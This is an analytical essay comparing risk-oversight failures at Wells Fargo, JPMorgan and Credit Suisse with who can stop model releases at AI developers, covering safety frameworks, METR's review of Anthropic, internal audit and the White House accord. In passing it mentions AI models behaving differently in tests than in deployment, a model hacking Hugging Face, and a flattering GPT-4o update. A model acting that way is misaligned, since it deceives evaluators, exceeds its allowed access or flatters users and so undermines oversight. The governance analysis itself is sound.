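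Loughlin wrote in his self-review for 2013 that he "should have pushed harder." He did push from early 2014, when he put sales practices on the list of significant risks that went to the board. But at a meeting that April he still had to ask how many people the division had fired for sales misconduct the year before, and he was surprised to learn that it was about 1,000. Over the following months the division persuaded him, and in December he told the chair of the board's risk committee that there was a "good story" to tell. In February 2015 management lowered the risk rating from high to medium, and Loughlin recommended no pay cuts for 2014, though he thought the decision was close. Los Angeles sued the bank in May.

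A different reporting line would therefore have solved only part of the problem. Loughlin could go directly to the board and eventually did, but he depended on Tolstedt's division for much of what he knew. His own department assigned no one specific responsibility for sales practices until 2015, and the unit it set up late that year acknowledged in May 2016 that it had "considerable work to do".

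In 2016 the bank moved 4,100 risk employees from the divisions into the central risk department, and planned to move another 1,100 in 2017. Divisional risk officers now reported to the chief risk officer. The directors concluded that events had proved the need for a strong central risk function, but that this had been less obvious at the time. In 2013 a 402-page review of the bank's risk management by the consultancy McKinsey had recommended closer central oversight without centralising the staff. Blaming the organisational structure is also convenient for a board, but the emails and testimony in this case support the directors' account.

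### Lawyers and auditors who took one case at a time

Wells Fargo's employment lawyers had known about large-scale sales misconduct since at least 2002, when investigators found that almost an entire branch in Colorado had cheated in a sales promotion. The bank's insurance against staff dishonesty would normally have required it to dismiss everyone involved, which would have left the branch without most of its tellers and bankers. The bank asked the insurer for an exception and got one.

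Group dismissals recurred over the next ten years. The lawyers advised on them and generally judged the problem by what it cost in court, which was very little. Over one 18-month period, all the lawsuits from staff dismissed for sales misconduct settled for less than $1 million. From about 2011, some of the lawyers recognised that sales pressure was the root cause and worried about the bank's reputation. But the department as a whole still thought that staff were cheating the bonus plan and not the customers, so its senior lawyers saw little need to escalate the matter.

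The auditors assessed whether the bank caught offenders, not whether it was causing the misconduct. In December 2013, the month of the second Los Angeles Times story, they rated the division's controls on sales misconduct "Effective" because the bank was identifying violations, investigating them and firing the people responsible. The year before, they had reviewed the branch bonus plans and judged that the measures of service and quality adequately balanced the emphasis on sales. They based this mostly on reading the plans, and interviewed no bankers about how the plans worked. They also rated the division's culture "Strong" in both 2013 and 2014, partly because risk management had "appropriate stature" there.

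In July 2012 Michael Bacon, who ran corporate security, warned senior auditors by email of "a spike in egregious Sales Integrity matters". They did not follow up. One assumed Bacon was already doing so, because his email mentioned project teams working on the causes.

Each department could defend its own narrow view. The auditors thought that finding causes was the business's job, while the business blamed a few bad employees. Personnel staff handled almost every case and held a great deal of information, but they had no way of combining it, and nobody added up the dismissals by quarter and asked why the total kept rising. The directors called this way of working "transactional", and Karp and Gonzalez conclude that firms should more often commission independent investigations into root causes.

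Bacon's investigators appear to have worked independently, and didn't feel that the business could overrule their findings. But they could only recommend dismissing individuals and had no say over sales goals. The bank moved them from the audit department to personnel in 2012 and to risk in 2014. An investigator's report in 2004 traced the cheating to fear of dismissal, but the investigators' later written reports to management seem to have given figures without causes or remedies.

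### A limit that moved

JPMorgan's risk staff had hard limits, which Loughlin lacked, but the limits failed. The loss-making portfolio belonged to the bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. A few traders in London used derivatives to bet on the creditworthiness of companies. According to the Senate subcommittee's investigators, the traders increased the portfolio's face value from $51 billion to $157 billion in the first three months of 2012.

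The bank's main gauge of trading risk was value at risk, an estimate of the most a portfolio should lose on 95 trading days out of 100. The Chief Investment Office had a limit of $95 million, and the whole bank had one of $125 million. In January the London trades pushed both over their limits, and the bank stayed over its limit for four days in a row. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, approved a temporary increase in the bank's limit to $140 million while the Chief Investment Office rushed out a new model for calculating value at risk. One of the office's own analysts had built the model, which ran on spreadsheets that staff updated by hand. On 27 January the new model cut the office's value at risk from $132 million to $66 million for the same trades.

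The office's limit stayed at $95 million. The traders were 39% over it under the old model and should have been selling, but under the new one they could add 44% more risk before reaching it. If a new model halves the measured risk of the same trades, the bank has to halve the limit too, or it doubles the risk it allows without anybody deciding to. There can be good reasons to replace a model that exaggerates risk, but a bank in breach of a limit is badly placed to judge them. JPMorgan withdrew the model in May and corrected the average value at risk it had reported for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

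Other risk measures also gave warnings. One limit capped how much the portfolio could lose from a tiny change in the price of insuring against default. The traders exceeded it in January and were more than 1,000% over it by April, while risk managers, who considered the limit out of date, discussed replacing it. In February another measure suggested that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year, and a senior risk manager in the office dismissed the figure as "garbage". The final loss was close to that figure. The match was partly luck, because the measure estimated an extreme case and was not a forecast, but the scale was right.

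JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office breached its risk limits and warning levels more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012. After a few dozen breaches without consequences, nobody had much reason to treat the next one as urgent.

### A client the bank did not want to lose

Credit Suisse had an independent risk department with its own limits on Archegos, yet Paul, Weiss (2021) found "a failure to control limit excesses across both lines of defense" (quoted in Moharkan, 2021, *What does Credit Suisse investigation into Archegos fiasco reveal?*). This makes Credit Suisse the most awkward case for anyone who thinks an independent risk department is the answer.

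Archegos used swaps, contracts in which the client collects the gains on shares it does not own and pays the bank for any losses. The client leaves a deposit, called margin, as security. The bank usually buys the shares itself to cover what it may owe. If the price falls and the client can't pay, the bank is left holding shares that have lost value, with only the deposit to cover the loss.

In 2019 Archegos asked for easier terms, and Credit Suisse lowered the margin on its swaps to 7.5%, fixed in dollars when each trade began. Suppose a client bets on $100 of shares and deposits $7.50. If the shares double, the bank pays the client the $100 gain and still holds only $7.50, so a 4% fall in the share price would use up the whole deposit. The shares Archegos had bet on did rise steeply, and the bank was still returning money days before the collapse, $2.4 billion in all, according to Bloomberg's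 *Credit Suisse Claws Back Pay as It Faults Staff for Archegos*. The bank had the right to demand more margin at short notice. Its staff proposed a stricter formula in February 2021, then let Archegos put off discussing it while adding new trades.

Credit Suisse's risk limits worked no better than JPMorgan's. In 2020 the bank's estimate of what it might lose if Archegos defaulted reached more than ten times the $20 million limit. A committee of senior business and risk managers discussed Archegos that September but set no deadline for fixing the problem, and did not discuss it again for nearly six months.

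Inexperience and thin staffing help to explain this passivity. The bank had been cutting costs and losing experienced people. It chose someone from sales who had looked after the Archegos account to run the American side of the small risk unit inside the business. The two co-heads of the business each believed that the other was in charge of the unit, according to Euromoney's *Unpacking the report on Credit Suisse’s Archegos disaster*. After the loss, the bank was rehiring risk staff who had recently left, at inflated salaries, as Catchpole (2021) reports in *Analysis Of The Week*, citing the Financial Times. The rehiring is weak evidence about staffing, but it suggests that the bank had lost people it needed.

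In Euromoney's reading, the business feared losing a client more than the risks the client brought. That fear looks absurd in hindsight, because Archegos paid the bank only about $16 million in 2020, and the loss equalled more than 300 years of such revenue. Lincoln Daily News' *Credit Suisse's Archegos post mortem slams management* (2021) reported that the lawyers found no fraud or illegal conduct. People with the authority to act on a clear breach chose to wait, partly because the client was friendly and had so far paid.

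In its *Response to the Paul Weiss report* (2021), Credit Suisse accepted the findings and promised to treat the episode as a "turning point" for its approach to risk. The bank collapsed less than two years later, for reasons that went well beyond Archegos.

### Do banks with stronger risk functions do better?

The inquiries covered only failures, so a better test is the study of 72 American banking groups that Becht and colleagues cite. The groups held 78% of the banking system's assets in 2007. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored each one every year from 1994 to 2009, mostly from its public filings, on six features:

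- whether it had a chief risk officer, or someone equivalent, for the whole group
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether that person was among the five best-paid executives
- that person's pay relative to the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in finance
- whether that committee met more often than the average one

They combined the six features into one index, using a statistical method that sets the weights from how the features vary together. Their main measure was tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. The typical fall was 4.7%.

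Banks that scored higher on the index one year had lower tail risk the next. An increase of one standard deviation in the score went with 5.4% lower tail risk in the simplest comparison, and 13.2% lower when Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank only with itself over time. The average fall on a very bad day would thus be about 4.4% or 4.1% instead of 4.7%, a modest effect in ordinary years. The estimated effect on profits in 2007 and 2008 is much larger. The same increase in a bank's score before the crisis went with an 89% higher return on assets, though Ellul and Yerramilli warn against taking the size literally.

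A bank's general caution could still explain both its strong risk function and its low risk. Comparing each bank with itself over time removes fixed differences in character, but a bank that becomes more cautious may strengthen its risk function and take less risk at the same time.

To separate the effect of a risk function from a bank's own change of heart, Ellul and Yerramilli looked at the years after the Russian debt crisis of 1998, when banks in general strengthened their risk functions. They used how much *other* banks of similar size had strengthened theirs to predict each bank's later score. The predicted score still went with lower risk. Since a change of heart at one bank can't explain what its peers did, this makes it more likely that the risk function itself was the cause.

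This method is clever but not conclusive. A 1999 law let banks expand into new businesses, which may have directly changed the risks of similar-sized banks. In the test that covers the most years, the peers' changes were also only a moderately good predictor, falling just short of the usual rule of thumb. A further test, which used each bank's own past to rule out reverse causation, also supported the result. But its check on the statistical assumptions returned a perfect score, which usually means that the check was too weak to find a fault. Ellul and Yerramilli believe that both explanations are at work and are very hard to separate. Strong risk functions probably reduce risk somewhat, but nobody can say with confidence by how much.

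The index is even less useful for choosing which features to copy. In the crisis years, higher relative pay for the risk officer, the feature Becht and colleagues single out, was associated mainly with higher profit. Fewer bad loans and lower tail risk were associated mainly with having a board committee whose members knew finance and met often. When Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself over time, neither feature alone had a significant effect.

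The index also records what a bank discloses on paper. Only 40% of the banks had a chief risk officer in 1994, but all of them did by 2008, so having one no longer distinguishes strong risk functions from weak ones. Wells Fargo gave Loughlin the title in 2010 and created a board risk committee in 2011, yet he had little power over Tolstedt. *Modeling the Relation of Bank Governance and Risk Management*, an Auburn University dissertation, replicates earlier work and then searches a larger set of variables for a better index.

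The banks that suffered most in 1998 had weaker risk functions than their peers over the following decade, and did not strengthen them any faster. Ellul and Yerramilli take this as a sign that a bank's attitude to risk is fairly rigid. It may also mean that a bad loss does not change who has power inside a bank.

### Conditions for an effective risk function

The three banks' failures suggest five conditions. Outsiders could check most of them if the company let them see its records.

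| Condition | What to check | Where its absence did damage |
|---|---|---|
| Separate reporting line | The head of the business cannot hire, pay or dismiss the risk officer | Wells Fargo |
| Veto | Work stops at a limit unless someone senior outside the business agrees in writing, and nobody changes the measurement during a breach | JPMorgan and Credit Suisse; Wells Fargo's risk officer never had one |
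| Protected budget | The board approves the function's staffing and asks why experienced people leave | Credit Suisse |
| Direct access to data | Risk staff can search the original records themselves, and a named person adds up cases across departments | Wells Fargo |
| Independent pay | Risk staff's bonuses do not depend on the revenue or launches of the business they check | Not shown directly in any of the three |

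The evidence for these conditions is uneven. The cases give the least support to independent pay, since none of the investigators showed that a risk officer kept quiet to protect a bonus. The evidence for it comes mostly from the experiment with Indian loan officers, who rated loans as safer when they earned more for approving them. Ellul and Yerramilli's results support giving the risk function standing and an attentive board, but their index doesn't measure vetoes or access to data, so the evidence for those two comes only from the inquiries.

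The veto also has drawbacks. A risk officer gets little credit for a good deal that goes ahead and plenty of blame for a bad one, so she may refuse too many deals. People in the business may stop worrying about risk if they think it is her job. A company could contain these problems by limiting the veto to a few serious matters and letting the chief executive or board overrule it, with written reasons that the auditors see. At JPMorgan, Dimon would then have had to explain in writing why the traders needed the higher limit he approved.

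A formal veto is easy to grant, and Credit Suisse's risk managers already had the authority to insist on a limit. How often they used that authority would be more informative than whether they had it. If a risk function has not blocked or delayed anything important for several years, either the business has been unusually careful or the staff have learned not to try. Interviewing people who left the department would be a good way to start finding out which.

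## Who can stop a model release at an AI developer

Credit Suisse's risk managers had the power to stop the business but did not use it. Safety staff at AI developers mostly lack that power. They test a model and report their findings, a group of colleagues may comment, and the chief executive or a few senior people decide whether to release it.

The table shows how five developers divide this work in their safety frameworks. Anthropic's row describes the version in force since July 2026. The other rows describe 2025 versions, and some details may have changed since. Companies revise these documents often, and Anthropic has issued five versions this year.

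| Developer (framework) | Assesses risk | Advises | Decides | Hears about the decision | Who else can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Its own experts, who draft a risk report | Colleagues and usually some outsiders | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | Board and trust, but only in one situation |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | Safety staff | Safety Advisory Group, made up of employees | Chief executive or a delegate | Safety and Security Committee of directors | That committee |
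| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Safety staff | Not specified | Internal councils, such as the AGI Safety Council | Not specified | Nobody named |
| Meta (February 2025) | Research and product teams | Reviewers from other departments | A group of senior leaders | Not specified | Nobody named |
| xAI (August 2025) | Staff assigned to particular risks | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Nobody named |

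Only OpenAI's arrangement gives a group of directors a general power to stop a release. At Google DeepMind, a council has to accept the safety argument before a model with certain dangerous abilities goes on general release, but the council's members work for the company. Where a framework names no decision-maker, whoever runs the company presumably decides.

### Two signatures at Anthropic

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), staff write a risk report every three to six months on the models that customers can use and the riskier ones in use inside the company. The report goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy. Together they decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to train or release, then share the decision with the board and the trust.

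The officer's signature looks like the veto that Wells Fargo's chief risk officer never had, but the policy has no rules for resolving a disagreement with the chief executive or for appointing and dismissing the officer. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, took the post in 2024. Being a founder gives him valuable standing to argue with the chief executive, but he also owns a large stake in the company, so his pay depends heavily on its success.

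The officer also proposes changes to the policy and rules on what it means. At JPMorgan, the people who had breached a limit also supplied the new way of measuring it. Anthropic's board must approve policy changes after consulting the trust, which is a better safeguard than JPMorgan had, though the directors hear the case for a change from the two people who want it.

The board and trust have to approve a risk report only when a "marginal risk" argument plays a major role in the decision to release a model. This argument holds that the model adds little danger because rivals' models are already as dangerous. Requiring extra approval for it is sensible, since any company can use it to excuse almost any release. However, the executives decide how to justify a release, so they also decide whether their case depends on the argument. If they conclude that a model is safe enough on its own merits,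 they need nobody else's approval.

Timing also weakens the directors' position, because risk reports don't accompany each release. If Anthropic starts using a much riskier model internally, it has 30 days from recognising the risk to publish an analysis, and its engineers may have relied on the model for weeks by then.

Under the policy, Anthropic promises to delay if it has a model that can dramatically speed up AI research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then hold back until it has a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. Anthropic itself judges whether it has such a lead, and with OpenAI close behind, it seems very unlikely to find the evidence clear.

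### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, a safety researcher, led the team. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team.

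Fortune reported that month that the team had never received anything close to 20%, and that the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips. Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. These accounts come from people who had fallen out with the company or spoke anonymously, but OpenAI never published figures that would contradict them.

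The promise was also weaker than it sounded. The announcement gave no yearly amounts, so the company could have given the team very little in the first year without breaking the promise. The promised amount was a share of a fixed total, so it shrank relative to the company's computing power as that grew. If a company's computing power quadruples every year, 20% of its 2023 total is 5% of its 2024 total and just over 1% of its 2025 total.

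Safety staff can't test a model thoroughly without chips, so a protected budget at an AI developer has to cover computing power as well as people. A workable rule would give safety staff a set percentage of current computing capacity and have directors check each quarter how much they received. Anthropic's policy puts the Responsible Scaling Officer in charge of making sure the work has enough resources, but it doesn't set an amount.

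### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The best public test of how a developer reports its own risks concerns the speed of Anthropic's research. If AI starts to do much of the work of improving AI, progress could outpace anyone's ability to check it. Anthropic has a threshold for this, which it counts as crossed if it observes or expects as much progress in one year as would previously have taken two, and the speedup could plausibly be due in large part to AI.

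Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 put the speed-up below that threshold, describing it as significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less certain in a private version, which gave a central estimate just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

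METR, the research organisation that evaluates models for several developers, had unusually good access to Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff, or roughly one for every thousand Anthropic employees, worked there for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI.

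Scores on Anthropic's in-house version of a broad capability index were rising an estimated 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. AI's share of the acceleration was guessed to be about 80%. Non-AI factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that the company had already crossed its early warning threshold by then. According to Brinsa, the evaluators thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

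Anthropic's statement was technically defensible because 1.97 is less than 2, but the estimate was far too uncertain to show whether the company had crossed the threshold. The private report included this caveat, while the public one gave a more definite answer. Any threshold with a single number will tempt people to argue over tiny differences. A policy could avoid this by treating the threshold as crossed whenever the company can't rule it out, as Anthropic did for its biological weapons threshold in 2025.

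The wording matters because Anthropic has to commission a full outside review when its report covers a model past this threshold and the public version leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. If the executives say "not yet", they don't have to let outsiders in. Anthropic had invited METR anyway, and the public knows about the gap between the two versions only because it did. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based mainly on what it expected from future models.

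Anthropic had also amended the threshold on 8 July, a week before the date of the models METR reviewed. The new wording excludes cases where AI helps enormously but other things slow down, leaving the overall pace of progress unchanged. METR found that progress itself had sped up, so the amendment probably didn't affect the disagreement. Still, a threshold deserves more suspicion when the company rewrites it while close to crossing it.

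METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers go faster. This is a fair concern, but readers can't check METR's reasoning and have to trust its judgement.

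*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), an earlier review done on worse terms, disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic did not do so and made no redactions. By November, METR had at least secured the right to tell readers that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them.

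### Delays that executives chose

Developers sometimes hold models back. In July 2025 Altman postponed the release of OpenAI's open-weight model to allow more safety tests, and it came out about a month later. The 2026 pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic are further examples.

In each of these cases, the company's own leaders announced the delay. That could happen because they take their safety staff's advice seriously, or because nobody else has the power to impose a delay. A launch that the chief executive wanted and someone else stopped would show that others have that power, but no developer has published such a case. The reverse happened when OpenAI released its flattering GPT-4o update despite its expert testers' unease.

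In a more serious case, the New York Times reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had ignored employees' worries about the security of its models months before one of them hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to the report, which was based on company emails and is relayed by Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, executives had called for faster testing, and it went ahead without adequate security checks. Newspaper accounts of leaked emails tend to select the most damaging ones, but nothing in this account suggests that the worried employees could have halted the tests themselves.

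OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee might have stopped launches without anyone outside the company knowing. Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs it, declined to tell the Associated Press in November 2025 whether it had ever halted a release or demanded changes to one, because its proceedings are confidential. The committee could protect commercial secrets and still publish a yearly count of the releases it had reviewed, delayed and blocked, which would show whether it had gone several years without delaying or blocking any.

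### Directors, trustees and founders

The committee has strong formal powers. The attorney general of Delaware, where OpenAI is registered, obtained an assurance that the committee could halt a release even if the company's own rules allowed it. The committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, a charity that kept about 26% of the company's shares and the right to appoint the company's directors when OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. Kolter sits on the foundation's board but is only an observer on the company's. Most of the foundation's other directors sat on both boards, though, so largely the same people oversaw the company and ran it for its shareholders.

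OpenAI's history also shows that a board may have the legal power to dismiss a chief executive but be unable to make the dismissal last. In November 2023 the directors of the charity that controlled the company dismissed Altman. More than 700 of its roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, its biggest investor, and he was back within five days. Three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board. Employees had many reasons to support him, including loyalty and the board's failure to explain the dismissal, but they were also about to sell shares in a deal that depended on the company surviving.

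Anthropic has tried to build a check that doesn't depend on shareholders. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust elects some of the directors and can remove them, and the founders designed it to elect a majority eventually. According to Anthropic (2026), the trustees hold no equity and are independent of management and investors. The company announced in July that Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve during the financial crisis, had joined them.

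Since April 2026 the trust has been able to demand an outside review of a risk report, and the company needs its approval for the choice of reviewers. A release that depends on the marginal risk argument also needs the trust's approval. In other cases the trust can only replace directors, and the new directors could then replace the chief executive. That threat might influence him over a year, but replacing directors takes much too long to stop a launch that is days away.

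Shareholders could also weaken the trust. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes, employees have their own share class, and Mowshowitz interprets the arrangement as letting the two groups together overrule the trust. If he is right, the people whose wealth depends most on the share price could remove a check that was meant to be independent of it.

One safety advantage of the founders' majority is that outside investors can't vote out a chief executive for delaying a model. Amodei can therefore order a six-week pause that the head of an ordinary listed company might not be able to risk. But the same majority would protect him, or a successor who inherited his allies, from shareholders who thought he was being reckless.

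Founders have similar control at other developers. Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60% of the votes at Meta, Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold about half at Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk controls SpaceX, which owns xAI. None of these companies has a body like Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's foundation. A Meta director who wanted to block a release would be opposing Zuckerberg, who can decide whether she stays on the board.

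### The case for internal audit

Directors also need to know what is happening inside the company, but most work part-time and learn about it from the executives they are supposed to oversee. Schuett argues that internal auditors would help because they report directly to the board. The head of audit tells directors how far to trust the chief risk officer's assessment of how large a risk is.

A developer's safety tests could mislead its board in several ways. The company may not test for a dangerous ability, or a model may behave differently in tests than it does with customers. The engineers who test a model during training are often the ones who built it, and they want it launched. Auditors could interview staff, read the documents and sit in on the meetings where staff interpret the results.

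Schuett raises practical objections to his own proposal. He thinks auditors would have found flaws even in OpenAI's six months of work on GPT-4, and that this might have delayed the release by weeks or months. He replies that rushing is expensive too, since Alphabet lost 9% of its market value, about $100 billion, after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. When he wrote, hardly anybody was trained in both AI and auditing, and no method existed for auditing a frontier developer.

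*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) has since supplied some of the missing method. It compares audits at three levels.

| What auditors examine | A typical question | How fast the answer goes out of date | Cost | Disruption to launches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Do the tests reflect what it can really do? | Fast | High | High |
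| The systems around it | Would staff notice a theft of its weights? | Moderately | Medium | Medium |
| Governance | Who can approve a release or override an objection? | Slowly | Low | Low |

As the table shows, companies may prefer governance audits because they cost little and hardly delay a launch. These audits can be worthwhile. For example, an auditor who compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report could have raised METR's objection before publication. But they provide little evidence about whether a model is dangerous. Anthropic's policy already provides for an outside firm to review, about once a year, only whether the company followed its own procedures. Wells Fargo's auditors also reviewed procedures, and they rated the bank's controls "Effective" while staff opened accounts that customers did not want.

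Audit frequency is also a problem. Gomez and colleagues put the gap between major model releases at about 110 days, so an annual auditor would arrive after three launches. They suggest frequent checks on what changes quickly and less frequent checks on what doesn't.

Employees are easier to trust with secrets than an outside audit firm, but harder to regard as independent. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixed arrangement, in which the head of audit is an employee who brings in outside specialists and decides how much each of them sees. That looks right for AI developers, but it makes the head of audit very powerful, so the board should appoint her, not the chief executive. Even inside Anthropic, fewer people are now entitled to see everything. Since July the company has had to show its unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees, rather than to all staff with regular clearance as before.

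Alphabet and Meta already have ordinary internal auditors, as large listed companies do. How much time those auditors spend on AI safety is not public.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, whose administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI. The accord is two pages long and has four layers, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes. It had no dates, but the companies agreed on some with the government in December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

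| Layer | What it should do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and prevent it from hacking other systems | Publish a plan by 31 December 2026; minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix the faults | Set up by 31 December 2026 |
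| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hired by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing |
| Independent committee of the board | Hear from the control teams and from both sets of auditors, and make sure that faults are fixed | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

This is close to the three lines model that banks use, with an outside auditor added. The layer involving directors may be the most valuable, because auditors who report to a board committee don't have to persuade the chief executive to pass on bad news. For companies that named no one outside management in their frameworks, it would be a clear improvement.

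The accord doesn't give anyone the power to stop a release. The committee should make sure the company fixes the faults its auditors find, but the company could release a model first and fix it afterwards. Directors who wanted to hold a model back would have to rely on whatever authority they already have.

The accord also carries no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Duball notes that the government announced no way of enforcing it. The deadlines are still useful because they are public and easy to check. A company that has hired no auditor by January will have to explain why. Once the auditors are in place, outsiders will be able to check much less, because the reported terms don't require companies to publish what their auditors find.

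In August the government agreed a separate, voluntary framework with the leading developers under which officials can review frontier models, but it has kept the rules private (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*).

Illinois went further in July 2026, when it passed a law, SB 315, that requires large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. It is the first American state to do so. For at least a year before then, the accord's audits will be the main ones, and a company that dislikes its first audit can quietly narrow the next. Anthropic would accept a national version of the Illinois requirement. Amodei included testing and auditing among the five principles he wants in a federal law on frontier AI, along with embedded evaluators.

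### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The accord does not specify who may carry out an audit, what makes an auditor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that two companies could meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. An audit firm could help design a developer's safety controls and then certify them, or agree to leave the biggest risks out of the audit. Desai's company sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter standards, but the accord does have the gap she describes.

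Her remedies include minimum qualifications, disclosure of business ties and outside checks on auditors' work. These would help, but the developer would still choose and pay the auditor, who would have an incentive to avoid findings that could put next year's contract at risk.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much auditors' incentives can matter. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) studied factories that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had some of their readings retaken by someone else. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit, and the plants then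 cut their pollution.

The researchers changed several things at once, so the result can't show how much of the effect came from the payment and how much from the repeat readings. Gujarat's auditors were also measuring a quantity with a correct value. Even so, a company that picks and pays its own examiner is in the same position as those factories, and a reading of 1.97 against a limit of 2 is similar to what one of those auditors might have reported.

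Under Anthropic's rules, an outside reviewing organisation may not have a financial interest in the company, and its income and reputation should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. METR took no payment for its work at Anthropic apart from free use of the company's models, which it mostly needed for analysing the data. But Anthropic can still decide whether to invite METR back, and because METR exists to study frontier models, losing access would hurt it more than losing a fee.

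Copying the Gujarat system would mean charging developers a levy, paying auditors from it and having a public body assign them. But so few people are qualified that a random draw might keep choosing the same two or three organisations, and an auditor who moves between rival developers carries their secrets. Repeat readings may be the easiest part to copy. If a second evaluator with the same access reran a sample of the first one's tests, a developer would find it harder to benefit from a friendly auditor, whoever was paying.

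## How bad news is kept from boards and authorities

In May 2015, two weeks after Los Angeles sued Wells Fargo over its sales practices, the risk committee of the bank's board wanted to know how many people the bank had dismissed for sales misconduct. Managers told it 230. The bank's own investigators had counted 2,522 dismissals and resignations in 2013 and 2014.

### What the Wells Fargo board heard

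Enrique Hernandez, who chaired the committee, had asked for a presentation on the lawsuit and on sales practices in general. Stumpf read a draft and guessed that directors would want more numbers, including how many people the bank had dismissed in the past year and what share of staff that was. The next draft included one such figure, that the bank had dismissed about 1% of branch employees in 2013 and 2014.

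A lawyer questioned the basis for the 1% figure, and the drafting team deleted it during a conference call. Everyone on the call who was interviewed said they couldn't remember why. Wells Fargo's directors concluded from emails that Russ Anderson, the branch division's risk officer, had probably argued, with Tolstedt's support, that the figure was unreliable. The head of internal investigations had defended the data, which showed 1,229 departures in 2013 and 1,293 in 2014.

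The figure of 230 was real, but it described something much narrower. It came from an investigation that began in Southern California and looked for people who had made at least 50 improper changes to customers' phone numbers within three months. Hernandez criticized this threshold at the meeting, but directors left thinking that the bank had dismissed 200 to 300 people, mostly around Los Angeles. They still thought so in February 2016, when a board committee met to set Tolstedt's pay for the previous year.

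| Date | Recipient | What the recipient heard | What the bank's records showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most quarters before 2014 | Audit committee | Sales misconduct as one kind of staff wrongdoing among many | 1,229 departures in 2013 alone |
| May 2015 | Risk committee | 230 dismissals | 2,522 departures in 2013 and 2014 |
| May 2016 | Audit committee | 1,327 dismissals in 2014 and 960 in 2015 | Roughly the same |
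| September 2016 | Full board, through the settlements with the authorities | About 5,300 dismissals since 2011 | The same |

The directors wrote this account and have an interest in saying that managers misled them. But one participant wrote in an email at the time that the committee felt blindsided. Tolstedt also pleaded guilty in 2023 to obstructing a bank examination, in a case about a memo for the OCC. That memo, from the same month as the presentation, also left out the number of people who had lost their jobs.

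The directors could have done better, though. The risk committee criticised the presentation harshly but accepted its figure, and a year passed before any board committee received the real totals. By May 2016 the audit committee knew of 2,287 of the 5,300 dismissals, so its members should have been less surprised by the September figure.

### Where the information disappeared

Tolstedt's colleagues described her as "obsessed" with control, especially over bad news. In October 2013 she complained to Loughlin, the chief risk officer, that his staff had discussed sales practices with her employees without involving her. Russ Anderson told the head of corporate security that his reports made the problem sound "so much worse than it is". When risk staff wanted a slide on the current state of sales practices, she preferred to discuss it aloud because regulators would see the slides.

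Bad news can be lost on its way to the board without anyone lying. If four managers in a row each leave out 40% of the bad news they receive, about 13% of it reaches the board. The risk committee received about 9% of the bad news.

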